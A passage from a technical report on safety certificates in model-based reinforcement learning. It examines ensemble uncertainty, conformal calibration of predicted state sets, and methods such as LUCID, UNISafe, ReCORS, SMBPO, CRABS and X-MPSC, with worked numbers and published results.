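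The researchers first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but suboptimal policy and trained the networks on them. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. In 75 further episodes with each of three seeds, SBSRL earned more reward than the first policy and stayed within the cost limit. A version that averaged the cost estimates instead of checking each one had higher costs.

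The neural version also stayed within its limits on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs each. In a separate cart-pole test, five networks were enough to stay within the limit, and larger ensembles stayed further below it but performed slightly worse. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this version a heuristic and says that its theorems for Gaussian processes do not cover it. Nothing guarantees that one of five trained networks is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics.

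### Errors that all the networks share

The lemma relies on independent draws that spread over all plausible systems. Trained networks don't spread out this way, because training fits them all to the same data and they usually share the same design, so they can all be wrong in the same direction.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten networks trained to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash. Nine of them had almost the same error on test simulations, between 2.45% and 2.50%. A band of two standard deviations around the ensemble's mean should have contained the correct result about 95% of the time, but it did so only 42.2% of the time on average, and 5% in the worst of five test runs. The networks agreed closely but shared an error larger than their disagreement. In three runs, the tenth, less accurate network widened the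 band and raised coverage to between 65% and 67%.

This was not a control task, but a simple calculation shows why the same problem would matter for a certificate. Suppose the value of the next state depends on one quantity, such as the stopping distance, and each network predicts it with a shared optimistic error plus an independent Gaussian error. The lower bound is sure to hold at this step if at least one network is too pessimistic. The following table gives the shared error as a multiple of the standard deviation of the independent errors.

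| Shared error | Chance that one of five networks is pessimistic enough | Networks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 5 |
| 1 | 58% | 18 |
| 2 | 11% | 131 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2,218 |

Five networks are enough if they share no error, but even a hundred are almost useless if their shared error is three times their individual spread. In that case, widening the set or collecting better data works better than training more networks.

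Researchers rarely use more than ten networks in an ensemble. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used five, seven or ten and found no appreciable improvement beyond ten. It also notes that ensembles have good coverage outside the training data in some examples, but rarely as good as Gaussian processes. Its experiments were about exploration, so they don't show how many networks a safety certificate needs.

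### When predictions drift back to familiar states

A network's errors can also stay hidden over a long simulation. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from camera images. These models compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how this list changes. The paper's main example is the model inside Dreamer, a widely used learning method.

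The researchers trained the model on four simulated tasks, including robot walking and hopping, with five runs per task. They trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and used the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty. For each run, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest uncertainty and the ten with the highest, then had the model predict 50 steps ahead without new images. To measure the error, they compared the predicted positions of the robot's body with those from a simulator given the same actions.

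From familiar starting states, the error grew over the 50 steps, but the disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar ones, the disagreement started high and quickly fell to the level of the familiar states, even though the predictions were still wrong. In two-dimensional plots of the latent states, Berger and colleagues saw that the model's predictions tended to drift back towards states that were common in the training data, where the networks agreed again although the real robot was somewhere else. They describe this drift as an observation, not a definitive finding.

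The model also systematically overestimated the reward along these paths. This is probably because a well-trained agent's data mostly show successful behaviour, so predictions that drift towards familiar states also drift towards high rewards. When the model received a new image at each step, its reward predictions were accurate.

For a pessimistic Q-value, this combination is worse than a large random error. Suppose a walking robot is about to fall from an unusual position, and all five models predict that it will recover its normal gait. The first set then doesn't contain the true next state. The later sets may be perfectly accurate for a robot that is walking normally, so nothing lowers the Q-value and the action passes. Checking for disagreement along the predicted path could still catch the error at the first step, where Berger and colleagues found disagreement informative, but checking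 only the uncertainty near the end of the path would miss it.

### Models of low-dimensional states

The same study found no such drift in an ensemble that directly predicted the joint positions and velocities of a running robot. From an unfamiliar starting state, the ensemble's predictions became unstable and its members continued to disagree strongly. The problem may therefore come from modeling compressed images, and ensembles may work better when the program can measure the physical state.

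*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, which shares two authors with *Biased Dreams*, argues for such ensembles. It compares maps of a model's error and of its networks' disagreement on an example whose true dynamics are known. Both are low near the training data and high elsewhere. The paper concludes that disagreement is a valid stand-in for error if the networks are flexible enough to represent the system. Its method stops a simulation when the networks disagree too much or when too many small uncertainties have added up along the path.

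With this approach, a one-wheeled balancing robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional predictive controller. In another application, a learned safety filter steered the agent away from failures and uncertain regions. It reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only limit the expected cost, but it offers no rigorous guarantee, according to its paper.

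Disagreement between ensemble members can even grow too large. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) used ensembles to estimate the positions of a small race car and a four-legged robot from sensor data. Disagreement was often at least ten times as high on unfamiliar data as on familiar data. The safety margins became so wide that the car stopped and couldn't continue. This was an error in perception, not in predicted motion, but it shows that an ensemble doesn't always become overconfident away from its data.

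These successes require less of an ensemble than a certificate does. To avoid the most uncertain regions, a program needs only an estimate of where errors are larger, and the designer can tune the threshold by trial. A certificate needs coverage, which also depends on how large the errors are.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured both properties on a published four-legged robot model that uses five networks to predict 45 state variables. At 100 steps ahead, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, so disagreement was a very good indicator of which predictions were worst. But the true value of a variable was within one standard deviation of the mean prediction only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated Gaussian model.

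Part of the reason is specific to this program, which at each step gives all five networks the same average prediction as their next input, so their differences never accumulate. When Singh let each network continue from its own prediction, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%. The five networks also share most of their internal layers, which limits how much they can disagree. But in every ensemble he measured, even predictions one step ahead, where errors have not yet accumulated, were off by more than the networks' disagreement implied.

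These figures give coverage for each state variable separately, but a predicted set has to contain the complete next state. If each of 45 variables were inside its interval 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 45 would be inside only about 10% of the time. The measurements come from 200 seconds of one robot walking with one gait, and it is unclear from the published files whether the model was trained on the same recordings. They are weak evidence of coverage in states far from the data, where it could be worse.

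Since the ranking was good, an obvious remedy is to multiply the disagreement by a factor. Singh chose a separate factor for each prediction length from nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. On the published model, this corrected the coverage at one standard deviation but not at two. The remaining misses were therefore among the largest errors, which are the most likely to hide a violation.

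## Setting the size of the sets from held-out data

Singh set his correction factors from recorded episodes, then had to test whether they worked. Conformal prediction also sets the size of the sets from recorded errors, but it guarantees how often they will contain the true next state. The guarantee needs no Lipschitz constant or norm bound, and it holds however bad the model is. But it applies to an average over data like the recordings, and a certificate often has to hold for data unlike them.

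### From errors to a radius

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the model $g$ on part of the data and hold out $n$ other transitions.
2. Compute the model's error on each held-out transition, $e_i = \|s'_i - g(s_i,a_i)\|$.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate $\alpha$ and sort the errors. Let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
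4. For each new state and action, use the ball of radius $q$ around the model's prediction as the predicted set.

With 99 held-out transitions and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.12 metres, every predicted set is a ball of radius 0.12 metres.

The guarantee applies to a new transition that is exchangeable with the held-out ones, which means all orders of the $n+1$ transitions are equally likely. The new transition's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. With probability at least $k/(n+1)$, this error is among the $k$ smallest and therefore no larger than $q$. Since $k/(n+1) \ge 1-\alpha$, the set contains the true next state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Seo and Bajcsy use this argument to calibrate the robot models described below.

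A constant radius is a problem for safety because the sets don't grow far from the data. The designer can fix this by dividing each error by the ensemble's disagreement before sorting. The radius is then $q$ times the disagreement. With $q = 4$, a disagreement of 0.02 near the data gives a radius of 0.08, and a disagreement of 0.3 further away gives 1.2. The proof still holds because it uses only the ranks of the scores. But the sets are wide enough far from the data only if the disagreement grows there as fast as the error does.

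### How much data a finite radius takes

If $n$ is too small, $k$ is larger than $n$, so there is no $k$-th error to use. Only an infinite radius then keeps the guarantee, and no action passes the threshold test. A finite radius requires $k \le n$, or

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

An unsafe action can get a false certificate only if a predicted set misses the true next state on at least one of the $H^*+1$ transitions that follow. For $H^* = 10$ there are 11 transitions, so to keep the total risk at 5% by the union bound, each set may miss with probability at most $0.05/11$, or about 0.45%. Calibrating the sets to this level takes at least 219 held-out transitions.

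Those transitions can't all come from one drive, because successive transitions aren't exchangeable. A car that is skidding at one step is probably still skidding at the next. The designer can instead record 219 separate drives and calibrate each step with the transitions from that step of all 219 drives.

It takes less data to score each whole drive by its largest error. If the largest error is at most $q$, so are all the others, and a single $\alpha$ of 5% covers all 11 transitions at once. Nineteen drives are then enough, and this number doesn't depend on their length:

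| Transitions to cover | Drives by the union bound, 5% risk | Drives by the largest error, 5% risk | Drives by the union bound, 1% risk | Drives by the largest error, 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 219 | 19 | 1,099 | 99 |
| 26 | 519 | 19 | 2,599 | 99 |
| 101 | 2,019 | 19 | 10,099 | 99 |

These minimums are only just enough. With 19 drives, the radius is the largest error in any of them, so it depends heavily on which drives the designer happened to record. The 95% guarantee also averages over the drives that could have been recorded. Assuming independent samples, Seo and Bajcsy give a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$ for the coverage that a particular calibration set achieves. For 19 drives, the true coverage is below 95% for 38% of calibration sets, and below 85% for about 5% of them. A designer who wants to be 95% sure of at least 95% coverage can record 59 drives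 and use the largest error among them.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the sets contain the true next state 99% of the time. They may do so because coverage is 100% on the 98% of states nearest the data and 50% on the remaining 2%:

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.99.$$

In those remote states, the prediction can be wrong half the time without violating the guarantee. More generally, if a group of states makes up a fraction $w$ of the data, average coverage of $1-\alpha$ guarantees coverage of only $1-\alpha/w$ within the group, which is no guarantee at all when $w \le \alpha$.

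The same problem affects unsafe actions, because they are usually rare in the data. Suppose 3% of an agent's trajectories begin with an unsafe action, and the sets cover 95% of complete trajectories. False certificates can then affect at most 5% of all trajectories, so the program could certify every unsafe action and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee usefully limits how often the agent makes a certified mistake, but it doesn't limit the proportion of unsafe actions that are certified.

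One remedy is to calibrate each group of states separately. For 99% coverage in the remote 2%, the designer needs at least 99 exchangeable transitions from those states. If only 2% of the recorded transitions come from them, that takes about 4,950 transitions overall. The groups can't shrink to single states because, as an earlier section explained, no method can guarantee coverage at every point of a continuous space without either assumptions about the dynamics or uselessly large sets.

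### Checking one fixed policy

An average guarantee is easiest to use when the designer wants to know how one policy will behave from a known range of starting states. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) certify policies in this setting in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. (This Ma is a different person from the other two cited in this report.) Their method, ReCORS, makes no assumption about the dynamics, which may be random, but requires the agent to observe the full state.

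To check a policy, the program first uses a set of recorded runs of that policy. It simulates $K$ steps from a known state in each run with the learned model and measures how far the simulated state is from the real one after each step. These errors give a separate radius for each step. The program then simulates the policy from new starting states and checks whether the balls with these radii around the simulated states all avoid the violations.

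The Bellmin operator chains one-step sets together, whereas ReCORS measures the error after $t$ steps directly. Each radius therefore includes the errors compounded up to that step. However, the radii are valid only for the policy that produced the recordings.

To cover the whole path, the program either applies the union bound or weights the errors at each step to keep the sets small and calibrates the largest weighted error. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 calibration trajectories and allowed a total miss rate of 10%. With the union bound, these settings give finite radii for at most 100 steps. The weighted version set aside 100 of the trajectories to choose the weights.

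Let $\hat x$ be the proportion of $N$ new starting states that pass. The theorem gives this lower bound on the probability that the real system stays safe for all $K$ steps:

$$\left(\hat x - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

The square-root term accounts for sampling error in the starting states, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that this term is too small. The experiments use $N = 2{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, which give a bound of about 0.83 even if every starting state passes. That is much too low for a car, but a larger calibration set and a smaller $\alpha$ would raise it.

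The theorem also assumes that coverage is guaranteed from every fixed starting state, but split conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. Suppose half of the starting states pass. If coverage is 90% from each of them, at least 45% of all runs are both certified and safe. If coverage is 90% only on average, all the misses may occur among the states that pass, which lowers the bound to 40%. In general, if a proportion $x$ passes, average coverage gives a bound of $x-\alpha$ instead of $x(1-\alpha)$. The difference, $\alpha(1-x)$, is small when almost every starting state passes, so this flaw has little effect on the strongest results.

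ReCORS also trains the policy to be easy to certify. In each round, it collects new trajectories with the current policy, updates the model, and trains the policy for both reward and safety within the estimated error bounds. It requires safety over a short horizon at first and lengthens the horizon as training proceeds. During training, a neural network approximates the conformal radii, because the program can't compute gradients through a quantile. The final check uses properly calibrated radii.

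Ma and colleagues tested ReCORS against five other safe-learning methods in seven simulated settings. On the cart-pole task, none of the other methods had useful guarantees beyond 20 steps, or one second. ReCORS guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps from starting states very close to upright. On some drone tasks, one or two of the other methods also had long guarantees, but only because the drone had learned to stay roughly in place. Where other methods earned more reward than ReCORS, their safety guarantees were much weaker.

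A guarantee for $K$ steps does not rule out a violation at step $K+1$. But in a deterministic system with rapid failure, a path without violations still shows that all but its last $H^*$ actions were safe, as with the 1,000-step drive in an earlier section.

### A worst case inside calibrated sets

LUCID, the method of Seo and Bajcsy, is closer to the Bellmin operator. It works with latent states, which a model like Dreamer computes from camera images. For each latent state $z$ and action $a$, the model predicts a probability distribution over next latent states. LUCID lets an adversary replace this distribution with a worse one from a set $\mathcal P(z,a)$.

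The set contains the distributions that pass two tests. The first limits a distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's prediction, which measures how much the two differ. The second excludes distributions that too often produce latent states unlike those in the training data. LUCID calibrates both limits on complete trajectories, using each trajectory's largest score on each test. If each test has a miss rate of 1%, then by the union bound a new exchangeable trajectory passes both at every step with probability at least 98%.

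The value is a discounted safety margin, like the one in the section on penalties, with a minimum over the set:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \min_{p\in\mathcal P(z,a)} \mathbb E_{z'\sim p}\,V(z')\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is a learned margin that is negative when there is a violation. Seo and Bajcsy prove in Theorem 1 that, for any fixed policy, the value computed with the worst distributions is no higher than the policy's value under any dynamics in the set. The proof is the same as for pessimistic Q-values and again relies on monotonicity and contraction.

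They acknowledge in Remark 1 that the theorem assumes perfect coverage, whereas conformal calibration gives only an average guarantee. In a second remark, they add that the program only approximates the solution. Neural networks represent the adversary and the policy, and the adversary is penalized for leaving the set but can still leave it. As with HAMBO, a poorly trained adversary can make the computed value too high.

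Seo and Bajcsy measured the combined effect of these gaps on a simulated car for which they could calculate the correct answer. Random disturbances changed its velocity by up to 30% of its speed along each axis. They calibrated LUCID on 1,000 trajectories and checked its verdicts on a grid of states:

| Predicted sets | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None, average prediction only | 33.7% | 0.0% |
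| Calibrated | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Calibrated, then half the divergence limit | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated, then twice the divergence limit | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| Calibrated, without the second test | 0.0% | 75.9% |

Calibration found a useful size, since halving or doubling the limit made the results much worse. But no unsafe state would have passed if the sets, the optimisation and the learned margin had all been perfect. The 6.6% is also well above the 1% permitted for each test, though the two figures measure different things. The 1% is a conformal guarantee over trajectories from random driving, while the 6.6% is measured on a grid that gives every region equal weight.

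When LUCID's filter controlled the car, 2.1% of 1,000 test runs ended in failure, compared with 21.8% for a filter that used the average prediction and 3.4% for one that used the worst of ten random samples from the model. On the grid, the sampling filter let through 1.7% of the unsafe states, fewer than LUCID, but wrongly rejected 16.2% of the safe ones.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that a second block slid onto a third. Even with fixed physics, the camera images left some uncertainty about the blocks' exact positions. With one of the task policies, 56% of runs failed without a filter, 39% with a filter based on the average prediction, and 18% with LUCID. A failure rate of 18% is still high for a method with calibrated sets.

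LUCID's filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13% on a real robot arm that served a fried egg from a spatula. Seo and Bajcsy calibrated the filter on 50 trajectories. By the formula above, 50 trajectories can't guarantee a miss rate below about 2% for either test, whatever $\alpha$ the designer chooses.

### When a new policy changes the data

The main objection to conformal certificates is that the held-out data come from an old policy, and the agent then uses the certificates to choose different actions. Suppose the new policy spends 40% of its time in the remote states of the earlier example, instead of 2%. If coverage there is 50%, the overall miss rate rises from 1% to 20%. The actual rate may be even higher, because a planner tends to select actions whose sets leave out the dangerous outcomes.

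Recalibrating after every policy update is circular for the greedy policy of Thomas and colleagues. New data change the radius, which changes the pessimistic Q-values and therefore the greedy policy, so the data again come from an old policy.

The designer can avoid this circularity by fixing a policy $\pi$ first and then collecting fresh trajectories with it. The program calibrates the sets on these trajectories and computes the pessimistic value of following $\pi$, rather than the value of the best response to each predicted state. The derivation in the section on coverage still holds with $\pi$ in place of the greedy policy. Therefore, if a new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, the probability of a false certificate at its start is at most $\alpha$.

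This approach still provides a proof, but the agent has to run the policy before it has a certificate for it. Crashes during these calibration runs are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot the designer needs another way to make the runs safe, such as a human supervisor or a trusted backup controller. If the supervisor intervenes, the recordings no longer show what the policy would have done alone. Every later change to the policy also requires new data.

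A second option is to correct the old data for the change in policy. If the designer knows how likely each policy was to choose each recorded action, the program can give more weight to trajectories that the new policy would produce more often than the old one did. The weights don't depend on the unknown dynamics, which are the same under both policies and cancel out. With the correct weights, a weighted quantile keeps the average guarantee.

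This can require a lot of data. Suppose the old policy picked one of three actions at random at each step, and the new policy always picks a particular one. Over 11 steps, only one old trajectory in $3^{11}$, or 177,147, matches the new policy on average, and all the others get zero weight. A finite radius at 5% risk needs 19 matches, which takes about 3.4 million trajectories on average. Zheng and Jin's method also uses only matching cases, but it avoids this problem because it concerns a single decision.

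If the new policy differs only slightly from the old one, the designer can skip the weights and accept a weaker guarantee. When no trajectory is more than $c$ times as likely under the new policy as under the old, the new miss rate is at most $c\alpha$, provided the designer fixes the new policy without using the calibration set. If each action is at most 1.1 times as likely as before, $c$ is $1.1^{11}$, or about 2.85, over 11 steps, so a 5% miss rate rises to at most about 14%. Over 100 steps, $c$ is nearly 14,000 and the bound is useless. The factor $c$ is one precise measure of how close a policy stays to its data.

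Seo and Bajcsy suggest adaptive calibration as a possible improvement. It widens the sets after a miss and narrows them after a run of successes, which can keep the long-run miss rate near a target even when the data change. But this correction may come too late for a certificate, because the first outcome the sets miss may be a collision.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Another way to stay close to the data is to forbid the agent from going where the model is unsure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, do this with a filter called UNISafe. It treats a prediction as a failure if it leads to a known violation or if its uncertainty $u$ exceeds a limit $\epsilon$. In place of the usual margin $\ell(z)$, the filter uses

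$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. An uncertain prediction makes the second term negative, and the reachability calculation then also rejects earlier states from which the agent can't avoid it.

The filter measures uncertainty at each transition, from the current latent state and the action, because a latent prediction can drift back to familiar states, which hides the error. Seo and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose training data included no drives into one of the forbidden regions. When the model predicts a drive into that region, the car's predicted position suddenly jumps to a safe place.

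To measure $u$, the program trains an ensemble in which each member predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next latent state. It computes the entropy, or spread, of the combined distribution and subtracts the average entropy of the members. The difference is zero when all the members predict the same distribution, even a wide one for a random outcome, and large when their predictions differ widely.

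Conformal prediction then sets the limit $\epsilon$. The designer has no labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions, so the program calibrates on familiar ones. Each trajectory's score is a high quantile of its uncertainties rather than the largest one, so a few noisy values don't determine the limit. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, at most a chosen fraction of the transitions in a new trajectory of familiar transitions will have uncertainties above $\epsilon$.

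This guarantee limits how often the filter raises false alarms, but not how often it misses a danger. With an infinite $\epsilon$, the filter would satisfy the guarantee and never flag anything. The filter's ability to detect unfamiliar transitions depends entirely on the ensemble.

In a test where the car's data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and approved 93% of the safe ones. Raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%. A method that judged only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar recognised 56% of the unsafe states, which is consistent with the problem of predictions jumping back to safe states.

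Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the task policy failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with a filter that accounted only for the recorded kinds of failure, and 20% with UNISafe. A version that measured only how far the members' mean predictions differed failed slightly less often, 18% of the time, but left the task unfinished in 28% of runs, compared with 8% for UNISafe.

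Seo and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee against failures. They assume that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and meets no new disturbances, and they note that the model can be wrong even about familiar transitions. To prove that an action is safe, the program would also need a bound on the model's error wherever it accepts a prediction. Knuth and colleagues have such a bound inside their trusted region, but it relies on an estimated Lipschitz constant, and conformal prediction was meant to avoid that kind of assumption.

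## What working algorithms compute, and what was measured

Thomas and colleagues published their theorem with a working algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). SMBPO uses the penalty, but it averages over the ensemble's predictions instead of taking the worst one, so its experiments don't test the theorem. Some later algorithms compute a worst case, but each takes shortcuts that its proof doesn't cover.

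### Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization

SMBPO extends an earlier algorithm called model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which trains a policy mostly on simulated experience. It first collects some data with a random policy and then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and add the transitions to the replay buffer.
2. Retrain the ensemble on all the data so far. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over next states, and training makes the recorded next states as likely as possible.
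3. Recompute the penalty $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards so far.
4. Pick states from the replay buffer and simulate ten steps from each with the current policy. At every step, a randomly chosen network makes the prediction.
5. Update the Q-values and the policy with batches of 10% real and 90% simulated transitions.

Short simulations that start from recorded states limit how much errors compound. But they should be longer than $H^*$, so that a simulation that enters an irrecoverable state also reaches the violation. Thomas and colleagues tried five and ten steps, and ten worked slightly better.

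The last step uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. Its critic is a neural network that estimates Q-values, and its actor is a policy that learns to choose actions with high estimates. For each transition, training moves the critic's estimate towards the target $r + \gamma \bar V(s')$. If $s'$ is a violation, $\bar V(s')$ is $-C/(1-\gamma)$. Otherwise, $\bar V(s')$ is the critic's estimate of the value of following the current policy from $s'$, plus a bonus for varied actions.

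If the networks predict different next states for an action, each prediction gives the critic a different target, and the critic learns a value near their average. The Bellmin operator would use the lowest target. Thomas and colleagues report that the average worked better in practice, probably because the minimum was too conservative and hindered exploration.

The minimum and the average can differ greatly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards from 0 to 1 and the published penalty for a ten-step horizon, a violation is worth about $-10.6$. Suppose each of five networks predicts either an immediate violation or a safe state worth 20. If one network predicts a violation, the minimum is $-10.6$ but the average is 13.9. Even if three networks predict a violation, the average is still positive, so the action would meet the safety threshold of 0.

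SMBPO never applies the threshold test. Its agent samples an action from its policy in every state, so it never refuses to act and has no backup plan. The algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, which guards against errors in the value networks but not against errors in the predicted next states.

### The 2021 experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots, with five random seeds for each algorithm. Hopper has one leg, Ant has four, and Humanoid has a human shape. For these three, falling over is a violation. In the fourth task, Cheetah-no-flip, the robot is a two-legged runner, and touching the ground with its head is a violation. The reward is for moving forward, minus a small penalty for large actions, and a violation ends the episode.

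The experiments compared SMBPO with two versions of MBPO, one with $C = 0$ and one with the usual bonus for staying upright. They also included four model-free algorithms, which learn to estimate risk from the violations they experience. Recovery RL, for example, switches to a separate recovery policy when the estimated risk is high, and SQRL rejects actions whose estimated risk is too high.

SMBPO earned similar or higher returns than the model-free algorithms with a fraction of their violations. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations. SMBPO still had some violations, which is unsurprising because it starts with a random policy and an untrained model.

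These results are from 2021, and the comparison has some limits. SMBPO can check every simulated state against the designer's list of violations, while the model-free algorithms have to experience violations to learn about them. Thomas and colleagues also tuned two safety settings for Recovery RL and reused them for the other three model-free algorithms. For one of these settings, the discount factor for future risk, they chose values of 0.5 and 0.6, so a violation five steps away counted at most 8% as much as an immediate one.

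Larger values of $C$ reduced violations in these experiments but slowed progress on the task, although in theory raising $C$ beyond the bound doesn't change the optimal policy. Averaging may explain the difference. In the example where three of five networks predict a violation, raising $C$ from 0.106 to 0.15 lowers the average from about 1.7 to $-1$, so the action no longer reaches the threshold. With averaging, the penalty determines how many networks have to predict a violation before the agent avoids an action, so the designer has to tune it.

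It is unclear how often the minimum is too conservative. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* later checked the cost limit in each of five networks on a real race car, and the car still improved on its first policy.

### A barrier that no prediction may cross

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, use the minimum that SMBPO leaves out. Both also worked on the 2021 theorem. Their algorithm, CRABS, aims for no violations at all, even during training. It learns a policy $\pi$ together with a barrier certificate, which is a function $h$ that marks a region of states as certified wherever $h(s) \ge 0$. The function must meet three conditions:

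- $h(s_0) \ge 0$ in the starting state $s_0$.
- $h(s) < 0$ in every violation.
- In every state with $h(s) \ge 0$, the policy's action keeps the whole predicted set inside the region:

$$\min_{s' \in \hat T(s,\pi(s))} h(s') \ge 0.$$

If the predicted sets contain the true next states, the system never leaves the region. In that case the region is a robust controlled invariant set, like $K$ in the section on the threshold test, and $\pi$ is a plan for staying inside it. CRABS needs no failure horizon, and its certificate does not depend on a penalty.

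The first two conditions hold because of the form that Luo and Ma chose for $h$:

$$h(s) = 1 - \ln\!\big(1 + e^{f(s)-f(s_0)}\big) - B(s).$$

Here $f$ is a neural network. The designer writes $B$ from the list of violations so that $B$ is close to 0 in ordinary states and above 1 in a violation. In the starting state, $h$ is about $1 - \ln 2 \approx 0.31$. In a violation, $B$ alone makes $h$ negative.

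CRABS has to learn the third condition. A search program maintains 10,000 candidate states to find those in the certified region from which a prediction leaves it by the largest amount. Training then adjusts $f$ and $\pi$ to remove these failures. An extra term in the training objective penalizes decreases in $h$ from the previous round, so the region tends to grow.

To explore, the agent generates 100 noisy versions of the policy's action and takes one whose predicted set stays inside the region. If there is none, it takes the policy's own action, so it always has a certified action as long as the third condition holds.

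This argument has two gaps. First, the search may miss a state where the condition fails, because 10,000 candidates can't cover a continuous region. Second, the predicted set contains only the mean predictions of five networks, which almost never include the exact next state. Luo and Ma call the set a coarse approximation and say they do not aim for an end-to-end formal guarantee. Using held-out errors to set a radius around each point, as in conformal prediction, would at least make the set cover more than five points.

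### Zero violations on four small tasks

Luo and Ma designed three of their four tasks so that the best policy comes close to a violation:

| Task | State variables | Goal | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 2 | Keep a pole upright | Pole leans more than 86° |
| Tilt | 2 | Hold the pole at about 24° | Pole leans more than 86° |
| Move | 4 | Drive a cart far from the centre | Pole on the cart leans more than 11°, or cart goes too far |
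| Swing | 4 | Swing the pole as far as possible | Pole leans more than 86°, or cart goes too far |

In Tilt, 24° is the largest angle at which the motor can still balance the pole. This is the leaning pole from the section on penalties. No single $H^*$ exists for it, so the 2021 theorem doesn't apply. The barrier certificate still works because it doesn't depend on how quickly failure comes.

CRABS had no violations in any of four training runs per task, and it achieved reasonable rewards on all four tasks. The methods that Luo and Ma compared it with had at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on a simple pendulum task, and had hundreds of violations across the tasks before reaching decent rewards. SAC, which also started from a safe policy and received a penalty of 30 for each violation, earned the highest reward on Move and Swing.

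This result depended on the learned barrier. When Luo and Ma replaced it with a handwritten one, the agent had many violations and earned little reward. They suggest that the policy sometimes couldn't find an action that kept the agent inside the region defined by the handwritten barrier.

Zero violations in 16 runs is limited evidence. If we treat the runs as independent and equally risky, the result is consistent with a violation in up to about 17% of runs. The count also excludes any violations during preparation. To obtain a safe starting policy, Luo and Ma trained SAC for 100,000 steps and picked the first intermediate policy that was safe. This training probably caused violations. An engineer with a real robot would have to avoid them, for example by writing the first controller by hand. For Move and Swing, Luo and Ma also trained the networks on 500 safe trajectories before CRABS started.

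They chose small tasks because learning an accurate model takes much more data when there are more state variables. In higher dimensions, they found it harder to get accurate and calibrated predictions even for states like those in the training data. The computation was also slow for such simple systems. A run of Swing took about 60 hours on one graphics card, including 33 hours to learn the barrier.

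### Planning with one tube per network

A predictive safety filter plans from the current state, so it doesn't have to learn a barrier for a whole region. X-MPSC, the filter of Gronauer and colleagues, plans with an ensemble of five networks. For a given sequence of actions, each network predicts a tube, a chain of ellipsoids around its predicted states. The ellipsoids grow with the noise that the network predicts. The filter accepts a plan only if all five tubes stay within the limits and end in the terminal safe set.

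Each tube uses the same network at every step, so the filter computes the fixed-model worst case. To justify this, Gronauer and colleagues assume that at every future step, at least one tube contains the real state. In the earlier example with ice and gravel, both models' tubes would stay on the road while the real car went over the edge, so the assumption would fail and the filter would accept the plan.

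They also allow the real state to lie between the tubes. The limits in their tasks are convex, so every point on a straight line between two permitted states is also permitted. If one network predicts that a robot will be 0.2 metres left of a corridor's centre line, another predicts 0.4 metres, and both positions are within the limits, then a real position of 0.3 metres is too. This partly solves the problem that an ensemble's separate predictions almost never contain the exact next state. It doesn't help with errors that all the networks share, such as when the robot is actually 1.1 metres left of the line. The argument also fails for an obstacle in open space, because tubes could pass on both sides of it while the real state, between them, hits it.

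The test tasks were a pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-jointed arm and a drone, with two to twelve state variables. For each task, a simple safe controller first collected 8,000 transitions, or less than three minutes of operation at 50 steps per second. Over five random seeds, the filter had significantly fewer violations than the other safe-learning algorithms tested, but it still had some.

Gronauer and colleagues added to each network a rough physical model whose parameters were wrong by 20%. This reduced violations by about another factor of ten, to none on the pendulum and almost none on the drone. The cart-pole remained difficult because the pole starts in an unstable position, so exploration soon reaches states where the controller cannot yet stabilise it.

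They also tried 54 combinations of settings on the pendulum. On average, larger ensembles had fewer violations, within the tested range of one to five networks. Longer plans made learning faster but led to more violations, possibly because errors compound.

The filter was too slow for a real robot. In a timing test on the pendulum, planning five steps ahead with five small networks took 0.6 to 0.9 seconds, but a controller running at 50 steps per second has 0.02 seconds for each decision. Planning ten steps ahead took about eight seconds.

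### Staying where the networks agree

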